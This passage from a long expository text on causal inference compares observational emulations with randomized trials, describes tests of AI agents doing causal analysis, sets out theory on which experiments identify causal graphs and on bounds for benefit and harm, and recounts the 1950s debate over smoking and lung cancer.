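One large organized test is a project called RCT-DUPLICATE. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report its emulations of 32 drug trials, 30 completed and 2 still running, in American insurance records. Across the 32 pairs, the correlation between the emulated and the actual result was 0.82. In the 16 trials whose design the records allowed the team to copy closely, it was 0.93. In the other 16 it was 0.53, according to Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence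 studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?*

An observational study that copies a trial poorly may disagree with it because it answers a different question. Some trials make patients stop an existing medicine on the day of randomization, which doctors rarely do in ordinary practice. Others start treatment in hospital, and insurance claims do not show drugs given there. A later analysis of 29 of the pairs found that these two features and delayed drug effects accounted for much of the variation in agreement. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* describes that analysis as exploratory. The split into close and loose copies was also made after the fact, so some copies could have been classed as loose because they disagreed with their trials.

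In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a wider collection of 106 pairs from 49 studies, mostly of drugs. The correlation between the paired estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the trial was closely emulated. The two results differed by no more than chance would allow in 79% of pairs (87% of the close emulations and 68% of the rest). The figure would be about 95% if both studies in every pair estimated the same effect without bias. This test is lenient, because imprecise studies can pass it even when their estimates are far apart. By a stricter measure, 59% of the emulations came within 20% of the trial's estimate.

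Averaged over all the pairs, the emulations were nearly unbiased. The ratio of the emulated effect to the trial's effect was 0.97, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.03. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so any single emulation can still be wrong. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* also found a small average difference but large individual ones in 29 earlier reviews of drug studies, most of which predate careful emulation. The median ratio was 0.92, but 43% of the comparisons differed by an amount the paper classed as extreme, and in 18% the two kinds of study gave significantly different estimates in opposite directions.

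### Advertising on Facebook

Insurance databases can cover millions of people but hold a limited set of facts about each, whereas an advertising platform records far more about its users. To measure the effect of a campaign, Facebook can withhold the advertisement from a random group of users and compare purchases. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) uses 15 such experiments in the United States to examine what an analyst would have concluded without the random group. It does this by comparing users who saw the advertisement with similar users who did not. An earlier version with 12 experiments contained 435 million records, each for one user in one study.

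The observational methods usually overestimated the effect. Gordon and colleagues report that in half of the experiments, every method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. People who see an advertisement were online, and the platform picks them partly because they are predicted to respond, so they would have bought more than other people even without the advertisement.

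More data about each user did not solve this. In a follow-up, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Moakler (2022) tried two methods on a much larger set of experiments (1,673 trials, according to slides by Meta and Northwestern), with thousands of recorded features per user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase was 5% in the experiments. Double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both who sees the advertisement and who buys, gave 24%, and matching on propensity scores gave 64%. They concluded that they could not reliably estimate a campaign's effect. Because the samples were so large, estimation error explains only a small part of the gap.

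### Analyses run by AI systems

Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, gave LaLonde's problem to an AI agent built at Netflix. The agent follows a fixed template in which it checks whether the groups are comparable, removes people without counterparts in the other group, runs established statistical software and then criticizes its own results.

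The agent's language model may well have been trained on text that gives the answer, $1,794. Chou and colleagues therefore resampled the data, renamed the columns and added a chosen amount to the trained men's earnings, which changed the true effect. On this disguised data, the model's estimates rose by about 80 cents for each dollar added, so it was not repeating a memorized figure.

Over 20 disguised versions, the agent's median error was 19% with the CPS group and 52% with the PSID group. When the same model wrote its own analysis code, it could not reliably keep its error below 100%. The agent declined to certify its PSID estimate in all but one version because the groups overlapped too little, and this caution is perhaps the more useful result. But Imbens and Xu found the CPS group unusually easy, and the disguise hid the answer only from the model. The template's designers chose its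 methods from a literature in which researchers have practised on these data since 1999.

Other recent tests measure whether an AI system carries out an analysis correctly, which would not by itself solve the advertisers' problem. In *VirtualTrialHarness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) had an agent select patients for emulated trials from complicated synthetic hospital databases. The agent produced every required output correctly in 137 of 144 attempts. On the largest database, an adapted rival system ran without errors in 41 of 48 attempts but was fully correct in only one, mostly because it returned no patients. *CausalVerify* (2026), a benchmark with planted effects, put the share of analyses that ran but gave a wrong answer at 15.5%, down from 56.1% under its first scoring method.

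### What good matches have in common

Some of the worst disagreements between observational studies and trials disappear when follow-up starts at the same time for both groups. In their review, Wang, Tang and colleagues mention a Swedish registry study of when patients with failing kidneys should begin dialysis. Like the earlier trial it emulated, the study found almost no difference in mortality between early and late starts. Conventional analyses instead favored late starts. Patients count as late starters only if they live long enough to start late, so deaths during the wait are left out of that group and waiting looks safer than it is. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* attributes many of the old discrepancies to avoidable mistakes of this kind.

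A comparable control group also helps. Comparing two drugs for the same illness is easier than comparing a drug with nothing, since everyone in the study was ill enough for a doctor to prescribe something. Among the 106 pairs, however, the quality of the comparison treatment did not predict agreement, possibly because nearly all the pairs had at least a moderately good one. Differences between the people studied may matter too. Two emulations that did badly used records in which 98.8% of patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial.

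Knowing why people got the treatment matters most, and it is the hardest thing to establish from records. Imbens and Xu reanalyzed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, whose prizes depended on luck and on things like how many tickets they bought. With six years of earlier earnings on record, the placebo tests found no effect where none should exist. For job training, a trait like perseverance may affect both who enrols and who later earns more, and neither survey measured it. *Endocrine therapies and mortality risk in postmenopausal women with breast cancer* points out that aligning an observational study's protocol with a trial's does not remove bias from such unmeasured traits.

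In the review's final model, the design features together explained only about 10% of the variation in how well emulations matched their trials, so they do not reliably predict how close a match will be.

### Questions without a trial

Every comparison here concerns a question that someone could test in an experiment, and RCT-DUPLICATE chose only trials that insurance records had some chance of reproducing. The agreement rates may not carry over to exposures that last for decades or that nobody could ethically assign. Agreement could be better or worse for these exposures. People run trials when the answer is in doubt, which often means that the effect is modest, and a bias that reverses a modest effect might not reverse a very large one. But people's reasons for taking up a lifelong habit are probably harder to record than a doctor's reasons for choosing one pill over another.

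The analysts also usually knew the trial's result. All the emulations in the 106 pairs came after the trial's publication, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol. This can bias the comparison toward agreement even without cheating, because analysts look for mistakes when their estimate disagrees with the trial and stop looking when it agrees. Studies that never matched may also go unpublished.

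Lars Hemkens and co-authors compared studies of routine health data with trials published later on the same questions. In 16 comparisons, the studies overestimated the mortality benefit by about 31%, with an interval from 3% to 65%. The studies were older and most were not designed to emulate trials, so this figure combines the effect of researchers not knowing the trial results with the effect of weaker methods. Registering emulations of trials whose results are not yet known would separate the two effects.

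Researchers can check an observational method against a trial before using it on questions the trial did not address. Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Observational Analyses Before Using Them to Address Questions*, emulated a Scandinavian trial of removing the clot from a blocked heart artery by suction. Like the trial, they found no difference in deaths or heart attacks after one year. They then followed the same patients for three years and looked at groups that the trial had under-represented. *TrialCalibre* (2026) proposes using AI agents to automate a version that goes further. It measures the gap between an emulation and a trial for a drug's existing use, then corrects the estimate for a new use by that gap. The correction is right only if the error is the same for both diseases. Doctors may prescribe the drug for different reasons in the new disease, and the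 first comparison would not reveal this.

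## What experiments settle and what they leave open

A randomized trial settles the average effect of the treatment it assigns. Researchers may also want to know which way a causal arrow points, how a treatment produces its effect, or whom it helps and whom it harms. Some of these questions need a different experiment, and others would remain open even after every possible experiment.

### An experiment that separates models B and C

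Assigning walking by coin toss could not distinguish model B, in which sleep influences walking, from model C, in which health influences both. Assigning sleep by coin toss could, for instance by sounding alarms at night in the bedrooms of people chosen to sleep badly. In model B, walking matches sleep with probability 0.8, so 80% of the good sleepers and 20% of the bad sleepers would walk. In model C, walking always matches health, which the alarms don't affect, so half of each group would walk.

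| Model | Effect of assigned walking on sleep | Effect of assigned sleep on walking |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.2 | 0 |

The two experiments together give a different pair of results for each model. They would not distinguish model C from a world in which walking and sleep are unrelated, since neither experiment would show an effect in either case. Walking and sleep are related in the original passive table, which rules out that world.

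### Interventional equivalence

Assume again that the records include every common cause. Hauser and Bühlmann (2012), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, extend Markov equivalence to experiments. For a given list of experiments, two graphs are *interventionally equivalent* if they can generate exactly the same distributions in all of them. A passive record counts as an experiment that randomizes nothing. Randomizing a variable deletes the arrows into it, and Hauser and Bühlmann prove that two graphs are equivalent exactly when both of these hold:

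- They are Markov equivalent.
- For each experiment, deleting the arrows into the randomized variables leaves both graphs with the same links.

For each variable, the theorem requires at least one experiment that does not intervene on it. An investigator who randomizes walking in every experiment cannot tell whether sleep affects walking or the two have no link, because randomizing walking removes any effect of sleep on it.

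In the example of working hours, walking, coffee and sleep, passive data left three possible graphs: walking ← hours → coffee, walking → hours → coffee, and walking ← hours ← coffee. Randomizing walking would identify the second graph, the only one in which the link between walking and hours would survive, but would not distinguish the first from the third. Randomizing hours would distinguish all three. Both links would survive in the first graph, only the link to coffee in the second, and only the link to walking in the third. This experiment would also settle the effect of walking on sleep without assigning anyone to walk, because it would show which of the two estimates supported by the passive data is right.

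### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments guarantee the whole graph, whatever it is. They assume no hidden common causes, no loops, faithfulness and unlimited data in each experiment. What an experiment contributes to a pair of variables depends on how many of the two it randomizes:

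- Randomizing exactly one shows whether it directly influences the other. If it does not, the arrow may point the other way or there may be no link.
- Randomizing neither shows whether they have a link but, in the worst case, not its direction.
- Randomizing both shows nothing about the pair.

Each pair of variables needs two tests. One experiment must randomize one variable but not the other, and a second must either swap their roles or randomize neither.

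If each experiment randomizes one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify the causal structure of N variables, provided N is at least 3. The investigator randomizes every variable but one in turn, which tests any two randomized variables for effects in both directions. For the variable that is never randomized, one experiment tests whether each of the others affects it. The remaining experiments randomize neither member of that pair, so they can reveal an effect in the other direction. Fewer experiments cannot guarantee success, because at least two variables would never be randomized. If the graph links every pair, those two may be next to each other in the causal order, and swapping them would change none of the results.

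Randomizing many variables at once is far more efficient than randomizing one at a time. Suppose each of eight variables has a different three-digit binary number from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so for every pair of variables some experiment randomizes exactly one of the two. All three experiments randomize variable 111, so none can reveal an arrow into it. Adding a passive dataset solves this, bringing the total to log₂(8) + 1 = 4 datasets. If the number of variables N is not a power of two, no variable needs the all-ones number, and log₂(N) rounded up is enough.

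For 1,024 variables the count falls from 1,023 experiments to 11, but ten of the 11 must set 512 variables independently at once. Eberhardt and colleagues also give a scheme for laboratories that can set only a few variables at once, in which 191 experiments are enough if each sets at most 16 variables. All these figures are for the worst case, a graph that links every pair of variables, where passive data cannot show the direction of any link. The four-variable example needed only one experiment because passive data had already fixed most of its graph.

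### Experiments with hidden common causes

The counts collapse if common causes may be hidden. Recall the example in which walking improves sleep by exposing people to daylight, while unrecorded health influences both walking and sleep. Add an unrecorded trait, say age, that influences both daylight and sleep. Does walking also improve sleep directly, by tiring people out? Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, analyses graphs of this shape and shows that independence tests cannot answer the question if each experiment randomizes one variable:

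1. Randomizing walking leaves it related to sleep either way, through daylight. Holding daylight fixed does not help, because daylight is a collider between walking and age.
2. Randomizing daylight leaves walking and sleep related through health either way.
3. Randomizing sleep cuts the very arrow in question.

An experiment that assigns both walking and daylight, independently of each other, shows whether walking affects sleep directly, because sleep then varies with walking only if it does. For N variables, an investigator may need N separate experiments, including one that randomizes all but one of the variables.

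The joint experiment would still be necessary with better statistics. Eberhardt gives two models, one with the direct arrow and one without, that produce identical distributions in passive data and in every single-variable experiment. They differ only when an experiment sets both variables. In the terms of the example, among people assigned to get daylight without walking, 77.75% sleep well in one model and 80% in the other.

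Even the joint experiment fails to detect walking's direct effect on sleep in a third model, where that effect depends on the hidden variables. Among people who get daylight, walking raises the chance of good sleep by 10 points in one quarter of the population, lowers it by 10 in another, raises it by 2.5 in another, and lowers it by 2.5 in the last. The average is exactly zero, and no experiment on the three recorded variables, alone or in combination, shows a direct effect. This is awkward for the philosopher James Woodward's definition, on which X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed. On that definition, walking is not a direct cause of sleep relative to the three recorded variables, but it becomes one when health and age are added to the set.

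Assumptions about the equations can replace the larger experiments. If all effects are linear, randomizing daylight gives its effect on sleep, and randomizing walking gives both its effect on daylight and its total effect on sleep. The direct effect of walking on sleep is then the total effect minus the product of the other two effects. Eberhardt reports that linearity makes single-variable experiments sufficient in general, even with hidden causes, loops and unfaithful distributions. He concludes that experiments cannot be a gold standard on their own, though he allows that the cases they cannot settle alone may be rare. This seems right for someone who wants the whole graph, but an ordinary trial still identifies the average total effect of walking on sleep without any of these assumptions.

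### Benefit and harm within an average

Opposite effects can also cancel in the simplest trial. If half of the patients in each arm recover, the treatment may affect nobody, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half, and enrolling more patients will not show which.

To see how much a trial reveals, let p₁ be the share of patients who recover with the treatment and p₀ the share who recover without it. There are four types of patient: those who recover either way, those who recover only if treated (the share who benefit, b), those who recover only if untreated (the share harmed, h), and those who never recover.

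1. The first two types make up p₁, and the first and third make up p₀. Subtracting gives b − h = p₁ − p₀.
2. Since h cannot be negative, b is at least p₁ − p₀. It is also at least 0.
3. Everyone who benefits recovers when treated, so b is at most p₁. Everyone who benefits fails to recover when untreated, so b is at most 1 − p₀.

If a trial finds recovery rates of p₁ with treatment and p₀ without it, the share of patients who benefit, b, lies between max(0, p₁ − p₀) and min(p₁, 1 − p₀). The share harmed, h, is b minus the average effect, p₁ − p₀. If half recover in each arm, both shares can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In an example from *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022), 49% of patients survive with a drug and 21% without it, so between 28% and 49% benefit and between 0% and 21% are harmed.

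For some temporary conditions, a crossover trial, which gives each patient both treatments in turn, can reveal individual effects. This requires that the patient responds the same way each time and that the first treatment has worn off before the second begins. The design does not work when the outcome is death. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give a procedure that decides, for any causal graph, which counterfactual probabilities follow from the results of all possible experiments. These results do not determine the joint probability of a patient's outcomes with and without treatment unless one adds an assumption, such as that the treatment harms nobody. They do determine how the people who chose a treatment would have fared without it when there are only two options.

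### What people's own choices reveal

That last quantity narrows the bounds. Mueller and Pearl imagine that the drug goes on sale after the trial and that 70% of patients choose to take it. Men and women did equally well in the trial, but their survival rates outside it differ. Among the men, 70% of those who take the drug survive, as do 70% of those who avoid it. Among the women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

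This is the same calculation that earlier showed how the AI system's patients would have fared with the doctor. Among the men treated in the trial, the takers contribute 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49 to the survival rate. That is the entire rate, so no avoider would survive on the drug. Among the untreated men, the avoiders contribute 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21, which is again the entire rate, so no taker would survive without the drug. The same arithmetic for the women completes the table.

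| Group | Share of their sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Benefit | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who take it | 70% | 70% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who take it | 70% | 27% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% |

Overall, the drug saves 49% of the men and kills 21%. It saves 28% of the women and kills none. The trial alone could not determine these percentages, but adding the passive records does. The records help because people's choices are related to how they would respond to the drug, and that same relationship confounds a naive comparison of takers with avoiders.

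The answers are exact only because every row contains a 0% or a 100%. Less extreme records only narrow the range. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) works through a variant with the same trial results, but where 29% of takers and 33% of avoiders survive outside the trial. The share who benefit is then between 28% and 40%, and the share harmed is between 0% and 12%.

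Passive data can also reveal harm without this arithmetic. If a treatment harms nobody, the survival rate among people who choose whether to take it must lie between the rates of the two trial arms. Among the men who chose, 70% survived, above both trial rates (49% and 21%), so the drug must harm some men.

All of this assumes that the patients in the trial are like those outside it, and that a treatment works the same whether a person chose it or was randomly assigned it. Dawid and Senn consider this implausible. They cite TARGET, an arthritis study with two sub-studies that ran under nearly identical protocols. Patients in the two sub-studies still differed noticeably from the start, and so did the results of those on the same drug. A trial and a market survey will usually differ more than these sub-studies did.

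### Should benefit and harm guide decisions?

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a serious decision because the drug might kill him. Based on the trial alone, the advice for both would have been the same.

Dawid and Senn call this way of deciding "dangerously misguided". If doctors treat every man, 49 in 100 survive, and no other rule that uses the same information about the patients does better. A doctor might take "first, do no harm" to mean that a death the drug causes counts three times as much as a death it prevents. She would then compare the 0.49 of men the drug saves with 3 × 0.21 = 0.63 for those it kills, and withhold it. Then 21 in 100 would survive. Dawid and Senn add that nobody can observe whether a patient who died on the drug would have lived without it, and that the question only makes sense if the outcome was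 fixed in advance.

Neither side overlooks as much as the quarrel suggests, because a doctor can ask patients what they prefer. Dawid and Senn agree that men who want the drug should get it and men who do not should not. Under that policy 70 in 100 men survive, as they did when men chose for themselves. When women choose for themselves, only 40 in 100 survive, so the better policy for women is to recommend the drug to all of them.

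Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, separate two meanings of harm. *Counterfactual harm* happens when a patient does worse with a treatment than the same patient would have done without it. *Interventionist harm* happens when a doctor gives a treatment that does worse on average than the alternative among patients with the same known characteristics. They say they promote neither notion, but warn that if policy-makers weigh counterfactual harm, "in general, more people will die". This is true almost by definition, since pursuing any goal besides survival reduces survival. The disagreement is over whether it matters morally that a doctor's action, rather than the disease, caused a death.

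Mueller and Pearl replied that an analysis without counterfactuals would miss the danger to men. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answer that it misses the danger only if the analyst ignores what the men would have chosen. Among men who avoid the drug, taking it lowers average survival by 70 percentage points, which is interventionist harm in a group that anyone can identify. They prove that whenever a trial and passive records together show that a treatment harms somebody, the same data also show that it does harm on average among those who would take it or among those who would avoid it. This is because the lowest possible share harmed within a group is the amount by which treatment lowers the group's recovery rate, or zero if treatment does not lower it. Detecting harm therefore does not require counterfactuals, but the theorem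 does not address how much weight to give detected harm.

The sharpest objection on that point concerned coherence. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes an example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. A person forced to play Russian roulette must choose between a gun with a 1/6 chance of death and one with a 1/7 chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the probability that the person survives with the safer gun but would have died with the riskier one is 6/7 × 1/6 = 1/7. The probability of the reverse is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Someone who gives lives saved by the safer gun half the weight of lives saved by the riskier one compares 3/42 with 5/42 and picks the riskier gun, which is absurd.

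Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge's choice between releasing arrested people and demanding cash bail. Release leaves 5/6 of them without a new arrest, and bail leaves 6/7. Bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of people but causes one for 12% who would not have been arrested again if released. They prove that a judge can give the second group extra weight and still satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, as long as the judge's preferences cover everything that could have happened and not only what did happen.

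That answers the charge of incoherence but does not supply the missing data. In general, a trial identifies the expected value of a decision only for *additive* utilities, which are sums of separate terms for the outcome under each option. The utility of the doctor who counts harm three times is not additive. Given only the trial, her net value for treating a man is b − 3h = 0.84 − 2b, which runs from +0.28 if nobody is harmed to −0.14 if 21% are. To tell whether to treat, she needs either records of free choices or an assumption that no experiment can check, such as independence in the roulette example.

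### If outcomes are partly random

Sorting patients into four types requires assuming that each person's response to each treatment is already settled. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drop this assumption and allow the outcome to remain random even after all its causes are fixed. They prove that, without further assumptions, this leaves the range for benefit and harm unchanged.

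The new setting allows different assumptions. Suppose every patient's chance of recovery is between 10% and 90% on either option, whatever their hidden condition. In the trial where half recover in each arm, the share who benefit is then between 9% and 41%, instead of between 0 and 50%. The minimum occurs when treatment doesn't change any patient's chance of recovery, which is 90% for half of them and 10% for the other half. Even then, 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% recover with the treatment and would have failed to recover without it, because the two outcomes are separate chance draws, though a critic may doubt that this counts as benefit.

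Data can sometimes refute the assumption, as in Mueller and Pearl's example, where no man who avoids the drug could survive on it. Real records rarely show such certainty, so a weak version of the assumption may be more believable than a world made up entirely of fixed types.

### Randomizing what each mechanism receives

An experimenter can sometimes observe a counterfactual directly instead of calculating it. In 2015 Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl described one way, which is to ask each person what they would choose and then assign the treatment at random anyway. Suppose that half the patients in each arm of a trial recover, while outside the trial half take the treatment and nobody recovers. Recording each patient's choice before randomizing would show that everyone chooses the wrong option, and that every patient would recover if a doctor gave them the opposite of what they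 chose.

In 2025 Arvind Raghavan and Bareinboim turned this into a general theory of *counterfactual realizability*. A counterfactual distribution is realizable if an experimenter can physically draw samples from it. Their main method is to randomize the value of a variable that one mechanism receives, while leaving it unchanged for everything else that depends on it. Placebo trials do something similar. Taking a medicine affects recovery through its chemistry and through the patient's expectations. A dummy pill produces the same expectations without the chemistry, so the trial samples how patients would do without the drug if they still had the expectations that taking it produces. If an unrecorded trait such as anxiety affects both expectations and recovery, experiments that openly give or withhold the medicine would not generally determine that outcome.

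Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that takes a causal graph and a list of what an experimenter can randomize, and decides whether a given distribution is realizable, meaning that the experimenter can draw samples from it. Even if she can vary the input to every mechanism separately, each variable takes only one value for each person, so she cannot sample a distribution that requires the same variable under two conditions at once. She therefore cannot observe a patient's survival both with and without a drug, or directly measure the shares of patients who benefit and who are harmed. The same limit can apply to two different outcomes. If a drug reaches the heart and the kidneys only through its level in the blood, nobody can observe a patient's heart as it would be with the drug and the same patient's kidneys as they would be without it, because that would require two blood levels at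 once.

What an experimenter can randomize depends on the system and can't be derived from the mathematics. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) studies how an agent should choose among such actions, and it requires an explicit list of them because a well-defined counterfactual may have no experiment that produces it. Chemists can make a pill that looks like a medicine but contains none, but for most causes that act by several routes, such as poverty or a warmer climate, nobody knows how to change the cause's value along one route without changing it along the others.

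## The dispute over smoking and lung cancer

Smoking and lung cancer is the standard example of a causal link that people established without a randomized trial. The rival explanations were the first three models of the walking table, with smoking in place of walking and cancer in place of sleep. Smoking might cause lung cancer (model A), an early stage of the cancer might lead people to smoke (model B), or an inherited trait might cause both (model C). A record of who smokes and who falls ill fits all three, so the argument from 1950 to about 1964 was over what else could distinguish them.

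### Twenty London hospitals

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others blamed exhaust fumes, tarred roads or tobacco. Two German studies, from 1939 and 1943, had linked the disease to smoking, but few English-language papers cited them until much later, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

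Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, sent interviewers to twenty London hospitals. For each lung-cancer patient, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who had some disease other than cancer. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker. The men's answers were:

| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 2 | 647 |
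| Other diseases | 27 | 622 |

The table gives an odds ratio of (647 × 27)/(2 × 622) = 14, which is close to the risk ratio when a disease is rare. It does not give anyone's risk of lung cancer, because the researchers fixed the number of people in each row. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 3 to 59, because only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers. The amounts smoked are firmer evidence. Among the male smokers, 26.0% of the cancer patients smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others.

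The interviewers nearly always knew who had been diagnosed with lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. This can be checked using the 209 patients who were thought to have lung cancer when interviewed but turned out not to. Only 16 of them (8%) smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 174 of the 709 patients who did have it (25%). The misdiagnosed patients' smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer, so neither the interviewers' expectations nor the patients' own fears explain the association.

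Doll and Hill then rejected model B because the patients had started smoking before they had any symptoms, and model C because they could not think of a common cause that would lead to smoking and then to cancer 20 to 50 years later.

Two larger studies recorded people's smoking habits first and then tracked deaths, which removed the problems of faulty memory and badly chosen controls. Doll and Hill enrolled 40,701 British doctors in the early 1950s, and the study followed them for 50 years, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 men for 44 months. Confirmed lung cancers other than adenocarcinoma killed about 3 per 100,000 a year among men who had never smoked and over 200 per 100,000 a year among those who smoked two packs a day or more.

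### Fisher's objections

R. A. Fisher thought these studies had only repeated one kind of evidence many times. He smoked and advised the tobacco industry, but his arguments need an answer whatever his motives. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he argued that reverse causation and a common cause remain possible unless someone assigns the supposed cause at random. Nobody could order some teenagers to smoke and forbid others to, so both explanations remained open.

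Fisher thought the most likely common cause of smoking and lung cancer was genotype. Inbred strains of mice differ in the cancers they get, so if smokers and non-smokers differ genetically, their cancer rates should differ too. As evidence that genes influence smoking, he reported in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958) that 12 of 51 pairs of identical German twins had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. When a critic suggested that identical twins might copy each other, Fisher replied in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on female identical twins. Smoking habits differed in 4 of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth, about the same proportion as in the pairs who grew up together (5 of 26).

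He considered the reverse direction possible but less likely. A precancerous inflammation might last for years as a slight irritation that people soothe with cigarettes.

The obvious replies to Fisher's genetic hypothesis were that heavier smokers get more cancer and that people who quit get less. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he dismissed both as "only reiteration of the main association". A gene could make people both smoke more heavily and be more prone to cancer, and people who find it easy to quit could have a lower genetic risk. In strict logic he was right, because some model with a hidden common cause fits any set of passive observations.

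The most awkward evidence Fisher raised against the causal explanation came from Doll and Hill's own study. If smoke causes cancer by touching the lining of the lungs, smokers who inhale should get lung cancer more often. But among the smokers in the study, 61.6% of the lung-cancer patients said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the controls. Fisher (1959), in *Inhaling*, compared men who smoked similar amounts and calculated that inhalers had over 10% fewer cancers than they would have had at the non-inhalers' rates. He asked why, if association proved causation, nobody had told the public to inhale to prevent cancer.

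Fisher also accused Doll and Hill of saying as little as possible about this result. That was unfair to the 1950 paper, which calls it anomalous and recommends accepting it for the time being. The British Medical Journal's editorial *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950) also reported the result.

### How strong the gene would have to be

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors replied by calculating what Fisher's gene would have to be like. Suppose that smoking has no effect and that a gene carried by a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers produces the whole association. If the risk of lung cancer is r₁ with the gene and r₀ without it, the observed risk ratio is

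RR = (r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p₁) / (r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p₀).

This ratio is largest when nobody without the gene gets lung cancer (r₀ = 0), where it equals p₁/p₀. So if smokers have k times the risk of non-smokers, the gene must be at least k times as common among smokers. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, gives the risk ratios they used as about 9 for smokers and 60 for heavy smokers. If half of all smokers carried the gene, at most 5.6% of non-smokers could. Even if every heavy smoker carried it, at most 1.7% of non-smokers could. The gene would also have to multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold. If its links to smoking and to cancer were equally strong, each would have to be about 17-fold, the E-value for a ratio of 9.

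Nobody in 1959 knew of a gene with either property. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) compares the required ratio of 9 with the two-to-one ratio in Fisher's twin data, but the required ratio concerns how common a gene is among smokers, while the twin data measure how often twins differ in their smoking habits. The twin data support an arrow from genes to smoking, but Fisher had no data linking the same genes to lung cancer.

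The inequality is a theorem, but ruling out such a gene still requires a judgement about the world. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, had already written that mathematical proof was impossible and that the case required other main causes to be highly improbable. In a 2009 commentary quoted by Schield, Jan Vandenbroucke similarly wrote that such a confounder could exist but that it is hard to think of a likely candidate. A weaker gene could still account for part of the association. If it were twice as common among smokers, it could explain at most a factor of two, so smoking would still multiply the risk by at least 4.5.

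The same arithmetic applies to Fisher's taunt about inhaling. In his figures for men, non-inhalers had about 1.4 times the odds of cancer that inhalers had, so a hidden factor only 1.4 times as common among non-inhalers might be enough to explain the difference. The difference also became insignificant when Doll and Hill compared the cancer patients with all their other patients, allowing for age and sex. According to a 1958 letter in The Spectator's *Lung cancer and smoking*, their larger study of 1952 seemed to show no effect of inhaling either way. Fisher was still right that the lack of an effect was awkward for the simplest theory. Doll and Hill suggested waiting until the size of the particles that carry the carcinogen was known, because size affects where in the lungs they settle.

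### What else the gene would have to explain

Fisher was right that a gene could account for any one pattern in the data, but it would need a further property to account for each new one. In the doctors' ten-year results, published in 1964, annual lung cancer deaths per 1,000 were 0.07 among non-smokers, 0.57 among men who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 among those who smoked 25 or more. By Cornfield's inequality, a single gene could explain these differences on its own only if it were at least 8 times as common among the light smokers as among non-smokers, 20 times as common among the middle group, and 32 times as common among the heaviest smokers.

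The gene would also have to be linked to when people quit. In 2000 Richard Peto and co-authors estimated that a British man who kept smoking cigarettes had a 16% chance of dying of lung cancer by age 75, in the absence of other causes of death. The chance was 10% if he stopped at 60, 6% at 50, 3% at 40 and 2% at 30. Doll and Peto had earlier compared British doctors as a group with the whole country, rather than quitters with other smokers. As the doctors gave up cigarettes between 1951 and 1971, lung cancer became less common among them relative to the national rate but other cancers did not, although the doctors' genes had not changed.

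The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson instead suspected selection bias in the cohorts. If unusually healthy non-smokers had been more likely to enter a study, smokers would seem to die more often at first, but the gap would shrink as the study went on. According to Zwahlen, Cornfield and his co-authors pointed out that the association was stronger later in the follow-up. This is also evidence against model B, because people whose early cancer had made them smoke should have died soonest.

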